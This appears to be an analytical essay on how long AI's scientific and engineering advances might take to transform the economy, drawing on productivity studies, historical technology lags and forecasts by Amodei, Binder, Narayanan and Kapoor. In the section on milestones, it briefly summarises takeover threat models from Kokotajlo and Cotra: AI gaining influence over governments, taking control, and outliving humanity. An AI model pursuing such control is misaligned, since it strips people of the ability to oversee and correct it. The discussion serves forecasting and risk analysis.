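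The actual gain is probably smaller. Workers may take some of the saved time as a break, or finish one task sooner and then wait for a colleague to do the next. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that making one task 10% faster may raise a firm's output by much less than 10%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. In a study by Baslandze and colleagues, more executives already saw gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones.

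National figures are no clearer. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the industries whose work AI could affect most. If AI were the cause, the differences between more and less exposed industries should have changed over time, but they changed little. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, by government statisticians, did find a productivity gain from AI, but the result weakened under different assumptions about when AI became common.

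Furman thinks a small gain has begun but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports Furman's July estimate that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. American output per hour grew by about 14% in that time, so AI would account for about 1/28 of the growth. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the newspaper that he found no gain in total factor productivity behind the growth of 2024 and 2025, and a fall in 2026.

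Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, is more optimistic. He thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms started to benefit from earlier investment (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The J-curve is hard to test without also measuring firms' investment, because it can fit both weak and strong productivity growth.

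AI's effect on spending is easier to see. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with one that had no data-centre boom, and found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The extra investment equalled 1.3% of GDP, but about a percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The effect was about 0.6% after including the rise in share prices, which encouraged people to spend more. This gain comes from building AI and would reverse if the boom ended, whereas a gain from using AI well could last.

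Four years of data can't show whether a large productivity gain is late or will never come. American factories still hadn't seen a large gain from electricity 30 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. AI has also changed greatly since 2022, so a firm that adopts it now is buying a different product, and some of its effects have had only months to appear. AI does show that a new technology can reach a billion people within four years without producing an unmistakable rise in productivity.

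### What AI's own discoveries have done

AI has also started making discoveries, each with its own lag before any economic effect. Carollo and colleagues mention the 2026 resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Engineers had already used approximate solutions for decades and checked them in wind tunnels, so the resolution did not help them build better aeroplanes. The major mathematical proofs of 2026 have had little economic effect so far.

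On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so that recipients can check who sent them. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). An international team had designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and the US standards agency NIST was considering it. The AI model developed and checked the attack using about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, as The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports. People mainly managed the project and verified the calculations.

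The designers only had to read the attack and check that it worked. An AI-designed drug has to go through trials in people, and an AI-proposed material has to be synthesized, pass durability tests and be manufactured. Drugs and materials have longer lags because someone must build or test something before anyone can use the result.

People could also check many of the proofs by reading them, but nobody's plans depended on the answer. HAWK was different because NIST was about to make a choice and was reviewing candidates to find such weaknesses. Researchers had broken earlier candidates too, one of them in about an hour on a laptop. On the same day, Anthropic published a second attack, against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack does not work on the full version, so nobody had to replace anything.

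The lag would also have been much longer if HAWK had already been in use. In 2005 researchers published an attack on SHA-1, which was used in the certificates that prove websites' identity. The main web browsers didn't stop accepting it until 2017, because companies first had to replace certificates, software and old devices. Withdrawing HAWK before it was in use avoided a similar replacement, but productivity statistics won't show that saving because they don't include avoided costs.

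HAWK doesn't show that AI's discoveries usually have quick effects, because any slower effects of those made in 2026 have not happened yet.

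## Whether the lags would last if AI also did engineering and adoption

Most discoveries, unlike the attack on HAWK, need a factory, a long test or a reorganised workplace before they have much effect. If AI could also do the engineering, run firms and direct robots, some of the resulting delays would shrink far more than others.

### What each delay consists of

Battery scale-up was delayed mainly by the need for thought, capital and time for physical processes. In other technologies, human choice, including habits, laws and decisions about whom to trust, also caused much of the delay.

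| Cause of delay | Main ingredients | Example | What AI and robots could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing know-how | Thought | 34 years from Einstein's principle to the proposal for the maser | Combine known results that people have overlooked | Experiments on questions that theory can't settle |
| Design and debugging | Thought, physical time | About eight years to make silicon's oxide layers dependable | Reduce the number of failed attempts | The length of each attempt |
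| Plant construction | Capital, physical time | Over two years to get the first cells from Tesla's Nevada battery plant | Supply labour day and night | Permits, deliveries and installation |
| Physical tests | Physical time | 52 weeks of treatment in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial | Choose better candidates and find quicker measurements | Waiting for slow effects |
| Old capital | Capital | American factories that kept their steam-era shafts | Make new plants so cheap to run that old ones close | Building the replacements |
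| Reorganisation | Thought, human choice | The change to a motor on every machine | Design the new layout, or start a firm that has no old one | Consent in existing firms |
| Trust and law | Human choice | The American ban on privately owned reactors until 1954 | Gather evidence and draft rules faster | The decision itself |

Missing know-how is the only cause that consists almost entirely of thought. Faster thinking would shorten most of the others without removing them.

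Capital may be a weaker limit than the table suggests. Machines and buildings come from earlier work, so AI that could do all of that work through robots could also make more capital. Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen and how much people would still decide for themselves.

### The case that the lags would last

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path to economic effect into methods, applications and adoption. Methods, such as large language models, increase what AI can do. Applications are the products companies build with them. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and widespread adoption may require new habits, laws and ways of running a firm. Each part has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

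Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on applications. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people, so companies could expand their tests only gradually.

Other knowledge exists only inside organisations and isn't written down. AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and firms may not want to share their data.

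Narayanan and Kapoor also describe software from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. A more capable AI engineer might have noticed this mistake before release. The self-driving example is stronger evidence that the lags would last, because even cleverer software would still have to be tested on real roads.

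In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improving AI would not remove these barriers, because the barriers lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from not replacing it is obvious. They also distinguished making a feature available from getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. But they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself.

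They have kept to this position as AI has improved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI speeds up the doing, but that better capabilities alone will not automate the other two. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, again argued that human and organisational change limits how fast society changes more than AI capabilities do.

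The argument depends on people continuing to make the decisions and do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make commercial sense. This reasoning holds as long as the benefit of people catching mistakes outweighs the delays they cause. If AI became more reliable than its supervisors, the same market forces would favour firms that supervised it less.

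### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei makes the best-known forecast of much shorter lags in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run, though it has no body. He guesses that it could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

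Amodei thinks that major tools and ideas, such as gene sequencing and better microscopes, appear about once a year and may drive more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that a shortage of talented researchers holds back these discoveries more than a shortage of money or experiments does, because the same people often make several of them and many could have come years earlier.

He also accepts several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits restrict what anyone can do. For these reasons he doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress in biology into one year. But he expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for instance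 by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

Clinical trials are the hardest test of Amodei's forecast. If trials and approval still took ten years, even a drug discovered on the first day would barely arrive within the decade the forecast covers. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs hardly work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. He thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

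A year is plausible for a vaccine during a pandemic but not for a drug against a slow disease. In the earlier lung disease example, a drug halved the yearly loss of lung capacity. A drug that stopped the loss completely would be twice as effective, but by the formula for trial size, a 12-week trial of it would still need almost five times as many patients as a one-year trial of the weaker drug. The short trial would be easy only if the drug restored lost capacity or if an early measurement reliably predicted later decline. Amodei hopes for such measurements in research on ageing, where the alternative is to wait decades.

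Amodei is also most confident where adoption is least likely to slow progress. He notes that doctors generally use drugs once they are approved, whereas regulation and public fear have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. He is less sure that AI can speed up economic growth, and calls 20% annual growth in developing countries a dream scenario. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but predicts slower progress, arguing that human failings, institutions and laws are harder to get around than Amodei suggests.

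### An industrial explosion

Some researchers think growth could speed up enormously without any new science. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and can therefore operate robots. Today, building more factories has limited use because there are no extra workers to run them. If factories could also make robots to do this work, each round of production could build the capacity for a larger one. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

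He estimates the speed from official tables that show what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings it owned. The method is easiest to see with a single industry. Let a be the share of output that the industry uses up in production and in replacing worn-out equipment, and let b be the capital it needs for each dollar of annual output. If it invests everything else in expansion, its growth rate is

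g = (1 − a) / b

Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, values invented for illustration. Then g is 71% a year, compounded continuously, and output doubles in about a year. If new capital takes a year to build, the doubling time rises to about a year and a half, because today's investment has to equip next year's larger industry.

Binder's results for the whole automated economy are similar. The last column shows what each doubling time would mean if it lasted ten years.

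| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reinvestment, no construction delays | About 1 year | About 1,000-fold |
| Maximum reinvestment, with construction delays | Well under 2 years | Well over 32-fold |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | 64-fold |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 | 32-fold to 100-fold |

These figures measure physical output such as steel, machines and electricity rather than GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. They also apply to an economy that has already automated production. Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

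Robots and computer chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Binder expects the true growth rate to be higher than his estimate, because manufacturers designed their 2017 methods around human workers, and AI could improve those methods.

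He also argues that the growth would continue even if a few tasks still required people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if those workers can learn the remaining task, but if the obstacle is a test that takes a year, more workers can't shorten it.

The estimate probably leaves out some of the delays that slowed earlier technologies. The tables show what a working factory buys, but not how long a firm waits for permission to build one or how long engineers need to make a new one work properly. As with batteries, many faults would appear only once the production line was running, even if AI could then diagnose them quickly.

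### How fast firms could build robots

The first few years of scaling up robot production depend on human workers and existing factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling about every eight years.

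Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots could do most manual work and demand for them was almost unlimited. In China the quickest new factories take six to nine months to build. In most Western countries they take two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. Manufacturers currently make about 3 million of one type a year, and a typical humanoid needs six of them. If all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number built in 2025.

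Denain and Rivière think that if the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 times the floor area of Tesla's Texas plant.

Ten million robots working every hour of the week would supply at most as much labour as 42 million people working 40 hours a week, roughly a quarter of the American workforce. That would be enough to change some industries but not to automate the world's physical work. Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years is somewhat more optimistic. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots helping to build other robots. They expect such help to speed up production later, once many capable robots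 are at work.

Historical cases suggest that money and urgency can only do so much to speed up the start of a new industry. During the Second World War, American output of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. Construction and supply chains would therefore probably add several years to the lag, far less than the four decades between Edison's power stations and the productivity surge in American factories.

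### Would new firms avoid reorganisation?

An AI-run firm could design its work around AI from the start, without having to persuade managers to abandon old routines. It could also write down how it does everything, so the AI would have access to more of the firm's knowledge. The history of electricity gives some support for the advantage of starting fresh, since electricity spread most easily among firms that were building new plants or had little old equipment.

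A company that starts from scratch avoids some delays but faces others. A new manufacturer still has to build a plant, find suppliers and win customers, and a new drug company still has to run trials. New firms also lack the unwritten knowledge that established firms have built up, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider one of the main limits on AI applications. A software company could probably get past these delays in months, but a steelmaker would need years.

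Some organisations also have no competitors that could replace them. Nobody can start a second air traffic control system in the same airspace, and a private company can't replace a court or a drug regulator. In these cases the existing institution has to change, however well AI could run a new one.

### Can competition force adoption?

Competition forces an established firm to change when a newcomer's full costs fall below the established firm's running costs. In the earlier example, an old factory spent $90 per unit on wages and materials, while a new electric factory's cost was $95, including its building and machines. Now suppose that robots cut the new factory's wage bill by 80%, from $45 to $9, but double the cost of its building and machines, from $20 to $40. With $30 of materials, its total cost is $79. It can now make a profit at a price below $90, so already owning machines no longer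 protects the old factory from competition.

If AI labour is as cheap as Binder expects, old capital would cause much less delay than it did with electricity. Newcomers would still need time to build enough capacity to serve the old firms' customers, and competition would not shorten the delay if the law kept newcomers out.

Binder thinks competition would also weaken such laws. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another state. A country that allowed them could soon outproduce one that did not. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* summarises his view that competition makes it hard for any country to keep growth low.

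Military rivalry makes this argument stronger for industry than for most other activities. A government may feel threatened if its country falls behind in making drones, but not if its country is slower to approve drugs. But many countries restricted or gave up nuclear power even though it also offered large advantages. The pressure to adopt automated factories would be greater if they doubled output every year or two, but until some country had shown that they could, governments would have to act on a forecast.

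Binder considers a few years of adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether suitable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That may be true for forecasting when transformation arrives, but it doesn't show that adoption would take only a few years. His main reason for expecting adoption to be that fast is that AI workers would be more like skilled people joining a workforce than a new machine that everyone has to learn to use. This seems right for remote work, but for physical work each AI worker would also need a robot.

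### How much engineering AI could do in 2026

Arguments for short lags assume AI that can do engineering reliably, and by late 2026 AI could do part of it. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

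Large projects are harder because they contain many such tasks. If a project required five in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish it without help 2% of the time. They could do better by checking their work and trying again, which is much easier with software than with a chemical plant.

The Remote Labor Index tests larger pieces of work, measuring how often AI agents' results on real freelance projects are judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

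Such fast progress makes it risky to assume that engineering will remain a human job for decades. But in freelance projects the client decides what to order and judges the result, so the index mostly measures the middle part of Narayanan and Kapoor's division of knowledge work. Neither measure includes running a factory or testing a physical product. Binder himself wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to the AI his argument requires.

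### Discoveries waiting for engineers

Better engineering could produce large gains from existing discoveries. If scientists make 100 useful discoveries a year and each takes 20 years to produce economic gains, then at any time 2,000 discoveries have yet to produce them. A shorter lag would bring many of those gains sooner.

Amodei's main example of an overlooked discovery is CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known of it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The six-month lag that Charpentier gave for CRISPR-Cas9 leaves out this earlier period. But some of that time went into research that AI could not have skipped by doing only engineering. In the 1980s scientists had found only unexplained repeated sequences of DNA, and experiments did not confirm until 2007 that these were part of a bacterial immune system.

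The stock also includes discoveries that nobody has found worth developing. Scientists understand the molecular basis of thousands of diseases that have no approved treatment. Some of these diseases affect too few patients to repay the usual cost of developing a drug, so cheaper design could make drugs for more of them worth developing. Trials would still take years, and it is hard to find enough patients with rare diseases.

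Nobody knows how much of the stock of undeveloped discoveries is useful. Few of the promising medical discoveries from around 1980 had led to a licensed treatment 20 years later, and many of the others may not work in people. Most of the crystals GNoME predicted still have no known use and no known way to make them. Automated engineering would probably produce its first gains in software, and in products that existing factories can make and engineers can test quickly.

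These gains could come before the science-automation milestone. To reach the milestone, AI would have to be able to do much of this engineering, which Karnofsky counted as research. It might master engineering earlier if another part of science proved harder to automate. The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly suggest that engineering would come first, because AI had already proved major theorems when the best AI agent could match professionals on only about two-fifths of freelance projects.

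Binder's forecast goes further, because it does not depend on any discoveries made after 2017. But the AI in his scenario can do every job that a person can do remotely, which would include most scientific research. It could therefore automate most of science by the time the factories began to multiply, even though the factories' growth would not require this.

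## Whether automating science is a good marker of transformation

How useful the automation of science is as a marker of economic transformation depends on what a forecaster uses it for. It could date the transformation, give warning of it, or mark the point after which people can no longer stop or redirect it. A long lag between automated science and the transformation makes dating harder but gives more warning, and it may not affect whether people can still change course.

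### Three uses of a milestone

A long lag does no harm to dating if forecasters know its length. If transformation reliably came 30 years after automated science, they could add 30 years to the milestone's date. The problem is that the lag might be 2, 10 or 30 years. If uncertainty about the lag is independent of uncertainty about the milestone's date, they combine as

total uncertainty = √(a² + b²)

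where a is the standard deviation of the milestone's date and b is that of the lag. Suppose a is 10 years. If b is 2 years, the total is 10.2, so the lag hardly matters. The total rises to 14.1 if b is 10 years and 31.6 if b is 30, when almost all the uncertainty comes from the lag.

A longer lag gives people more time to act on a warning. Two years is little time to pass laws or retrain workers, while ten years would allow both. Thirty years would allow much more, but people might stop believing the warning after a decade or two of weak effects. The milestone also has to be noticed to serve as a warning. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that anyone will know when AI first becomes barely able to continue AI research alone, because no company would hand over its research at that point.

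In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This point may have little to do with economic lags, and Kokotajlo thinks it could come years before world output accelerates. Transforming an economy requires new products, tests and factories, but gaining influence over a government might not. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might still pay for its advice.

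Kokotajlo points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. If he is right about AI, an economic lag of 30 years would give people no more time to act than a lag of two years.

A slow build-up of robots could still postpone the danger of AI systems outliving humanity. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that they could not do so unless they could run the power stations, mines and chip factories they depend on. That requires machines already in place, so the timing of this danger depends on whether building them takes 2 years or 30. But she also thinks AI could take control while still relying on people for physical work.

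### Research's share of growth

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that research is the wrong place to look for AI's main economic effect. They estimate that research produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year, and they attribute 0.4 percentage points of that to research:

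- Research paid for by private firms contributed 0.2 points, according to official estimates.
- Public research contributed another 0.2, because Fieldhouse and Mertens had credited it with a quarter of total factor productivity growth, which averaged 0.8% a year.

Half of the growth came from more capital per worker, and Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

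According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the official estimate covers only the spillovers from private research, which are the benefits to firms other than those that paid for it. The direct benefits to the firms that paid appear in the statistics as a return on capital. An index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* implies that these direct benefits added about 0.12 points a year from 1988 to 2022.

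The 20% also leaves out investment that research makes worthwhile, because growth accounting credits better machines to the spending on them, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) acknowledges. In standard growth models, capital eventually grows as fast as output, so the full effect of higher total factor productivity on output per worker is

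gain in total factor productivity ÷ (1 − α)

If α is 0.4, research's 0.4 points become 0.67. Including the direct benefits before dividing gives about 0.87, or 46% of labour productivity growth.

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gets a similar answer from a different starting point. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. He attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to education, 0.2 to a larger share of people working and 0.3 to better use of people's talents, which leaves 1.0 for ideas. The remainder could include improvements that didn't come from formal research. But Jones suspects the usual figures undercount research, because they leave out most of the effort of starting new firms.

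Other estimates are lower than Erdil and Barnett's. Government statisticians assume that private research produces spillovers worth 30% a year and public research 10%. Using those returns, *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* estimates that all spillovers contributed 0.18 percentage points a year from 1987 to 2016. The December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) lowered its estimate of government research's share of productivity growth from a quarter to a fifth, which would reduce the contribution from 0.2 percentage points to 0.16.

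| What the estimate counts | Points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers, at the official rates of return | 0.18 | About 10% |
| Erdil and Barnett's estimate | 0.40 | 21% |
| The same, plus direct benefits to firms | 0.52 | 27% |
| The same, plus the investment that research makes worthwhile | 0.87 | 46% |
| All ideas, in Jones's accounts | 1.0 | 50% |

The 20% is therefore a narrow count of research's share of growth, and a share of about half is defensible. Even if research accounts for half, the rest came from other sources, so Erdil and Barnett are right that research is not the only route to a transformed economy.

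A share of past growth also doesn't show where additional AI workers would be most useful. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. But the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. If AI supplied extra workers equal to 1% of the total workforce, they would raise output by about 0.6% in ordinary jobs. The same number of workers would expand the research workforce by about 20%, which could eventually raise output by about 2% if laboratories and computers expanded too. Automating all work would still be worth more in total, but a limited number of AI workers might add more in research.

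The gain from research would come later, however. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, estimate that productivity takes about eight years to respond to research funding. By contrast, an AI system that handles a firm's accounts can raise output once the firm has learned to use it. Broad automation can therefore transform the economy without the delay between a new discovery and its economic impact.

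Growth figures also leave out some of what people would value most. A cure for a common cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to output, and research on weapons or computer chips could change the balance of power between countries while adding little to growth. These are good reasons to care about automated research, but they don't make it a better guide to when the economy will change.

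### Which work AI takes over first

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will automate research late. They judged that AI could use reasoning alone to do only six of 14 tasks that a government survey lists for medical scientists, and only one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. AI that could do all of this, manage long projects and work with colleagues could probably do most other jobs too.

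The exercise is rough because the classifications are the researchers' guesses, which they extended to 12 research occupations using an AI model. Medical scientists also do more laboratory work than mathematicians or programmers. But the conclusion fits Karnofsky's milestone, which covers laboratory work as well as reasoning.

If Erdil and Barnett are right that AI will automate science last, this weakens the objection from historical lags, which assumes that science is automated first and the economy changes only later. Much of the lag would already have passed by the time AI automated science. The economic transformation could come soon after that milestone or even before it, and the milestone would give no warning.

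This depends on firms using AI for ordinary jobs as it becomes able to do them. Erdil and Barnett expect several years or decades of increasingly disruptive automation before AI takes over research completely. If firms were slow to adopt it, AI might be able to do every job, including research, while people still did most of the work. The order in which AI gains abilities would then be a poor guide to the order in which the economy changes.

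Forecasters who expect research to be automated first usually mean AI research, which is much narrower than science. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote the view that automating AI research is "enough", even if robotics and adoption lag behind, because automated AI researchers would solve the remaining problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

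There are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. Its researchers are so well paid that even expensive AI could be worth using in their place. Most of the work happens on computers, few regulations restrict it, and one excellent idea can make up for many failed ones. AI companies also understand this job better than any other job and have detailed records of how their staff do it.

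Cotra's forecast in Planned Obsolescence shows how AI might automate AI research before the rest of the economy. She expects AI to become able to continue AI research without people within a couple of years. After perhaps another two years, losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people would, and within a year after that, human involvement would only hinder it. AI would still have to take over the production of chips, power and robots. She thinks this would mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to operate.

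Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated AI research would accelerate progress for long, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and researchers and computing started out equally important, unlimited research effort could speed up progress only about fivefold. But the elasticity for AI research is unknown, and manufacturing may be a poor guide to it.

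*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a much faster result from a simple simulation. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth accelerates without limit within six years. Even here, AI automates more than research. An earlier review of growth models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who also worked on the simulation, found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

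The two orders are compatible, because AI could automate AI research early and laboratory science late. Suppose AI automates AI research in 2030, growth takes off in 2038, and AI automates the last laboratory work in 2040. Transformation would then come eight years after automated AI research but two years before automated science. Evidence from 2026 fits this pattern so far, since AI has advanced faster in mathematics and software than in work that requires physical experiments.

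### What other markers would have shown

Other possible markers include growth in world output, the share of work that AI does, AI companies' revenue and how fast firms build robots and factories. The histories of electricity and computers give some idea of how useful each marker would be. The table compares the closest American equivalents of these markers with the productivity surge of the 1920s and the revival that began around 1995.

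| Marker | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| First major product | Pearl Street power station in 1882, about 40 years before the surge | Microprocessor in 1971, 24 years before the revival |
| Growth in output per hour | Fell in the 1890s and rose after 1915 | Stayed low after 1971 and rose from 1995 |
| Extent of use | 25% of factories' power capacity in 1909 and 53% in 1919 | Less than a tenth of the capital stock in 2003 |
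| Sales | Missed the 64% of electric motor capacity that ran on factories' own power in 1909 | Integrated circuits rose from $4 million in 1962 to $2.1 billion in 1978 |
| New plant and equipment | Factory capital rose 71% from 1909 to 1919 | Investment in computers more than quadrupled after 1995 |

Output growth is the best marker for dating a transformation, because it is part of what forecasters mean by the term. But it gives no advance warning, and it can fall at first. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that US productivity grew more slowly in the early years of both electricity and computers than in the decades before. World output would have responded even later, because most countries adopted both technologies after the United States did.

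A long lag could also make the eventual change more sudden. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which inventions take several years to affect output while AI research keeps accelerating. By the time the first inventions have spread, much more powerful ones are ready, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. The latest American figures are hard to interpret as evidence for or against this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labour productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025.

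The extent of a technology's use is an earlier marker. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of each era to the year when the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Productivity growth rose about 25 years after each date. The similar lags may be a coincidence, because they measured electricity as a share of power and computers as a share of capital. A higher threshold would have worked much less consistently. Electricity passed 50% of factory power shortly before productivity growth rose, but computers never came close to 50% of capital.

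The share of work AI can do and the share it actually does are separate markers, and the gap between them shows how far adoption lags behind capability. The share AI can do is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a flawed way to predict automation, even when hundreds of experts help make the tasks realistic.

Revenue is easier to measure, but it measures what customers pay for a technology rather than how much they produce with it. Sales of integrated circuits grew 520-fold in the 16 years to 1978, and productivity growth did not revive for another 17 years. Revenue can also understate a technology's spread when its price falls quickly, as the price of computing did. Rising AI revenue would be good evidence that firms find AI useful, but weak evidence about when the economy will change.

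The speed at which factories and equipment are built is most useful as a marker if factories and robots are the main cause of delay. It would have given about ten years' notice of the surge from electricity, although American factories were also adding capital for other reasons at the time. It would have given almost no notice of the revival from computers. The growth rate alone can mislead because doubling output is much easier from a tiny base, as Denain and Rivière note about humanoid robots. The amount of work robots do in factories, mines and power stations would be a better marker, and would also show how close AI was to maintaining its own equipment.
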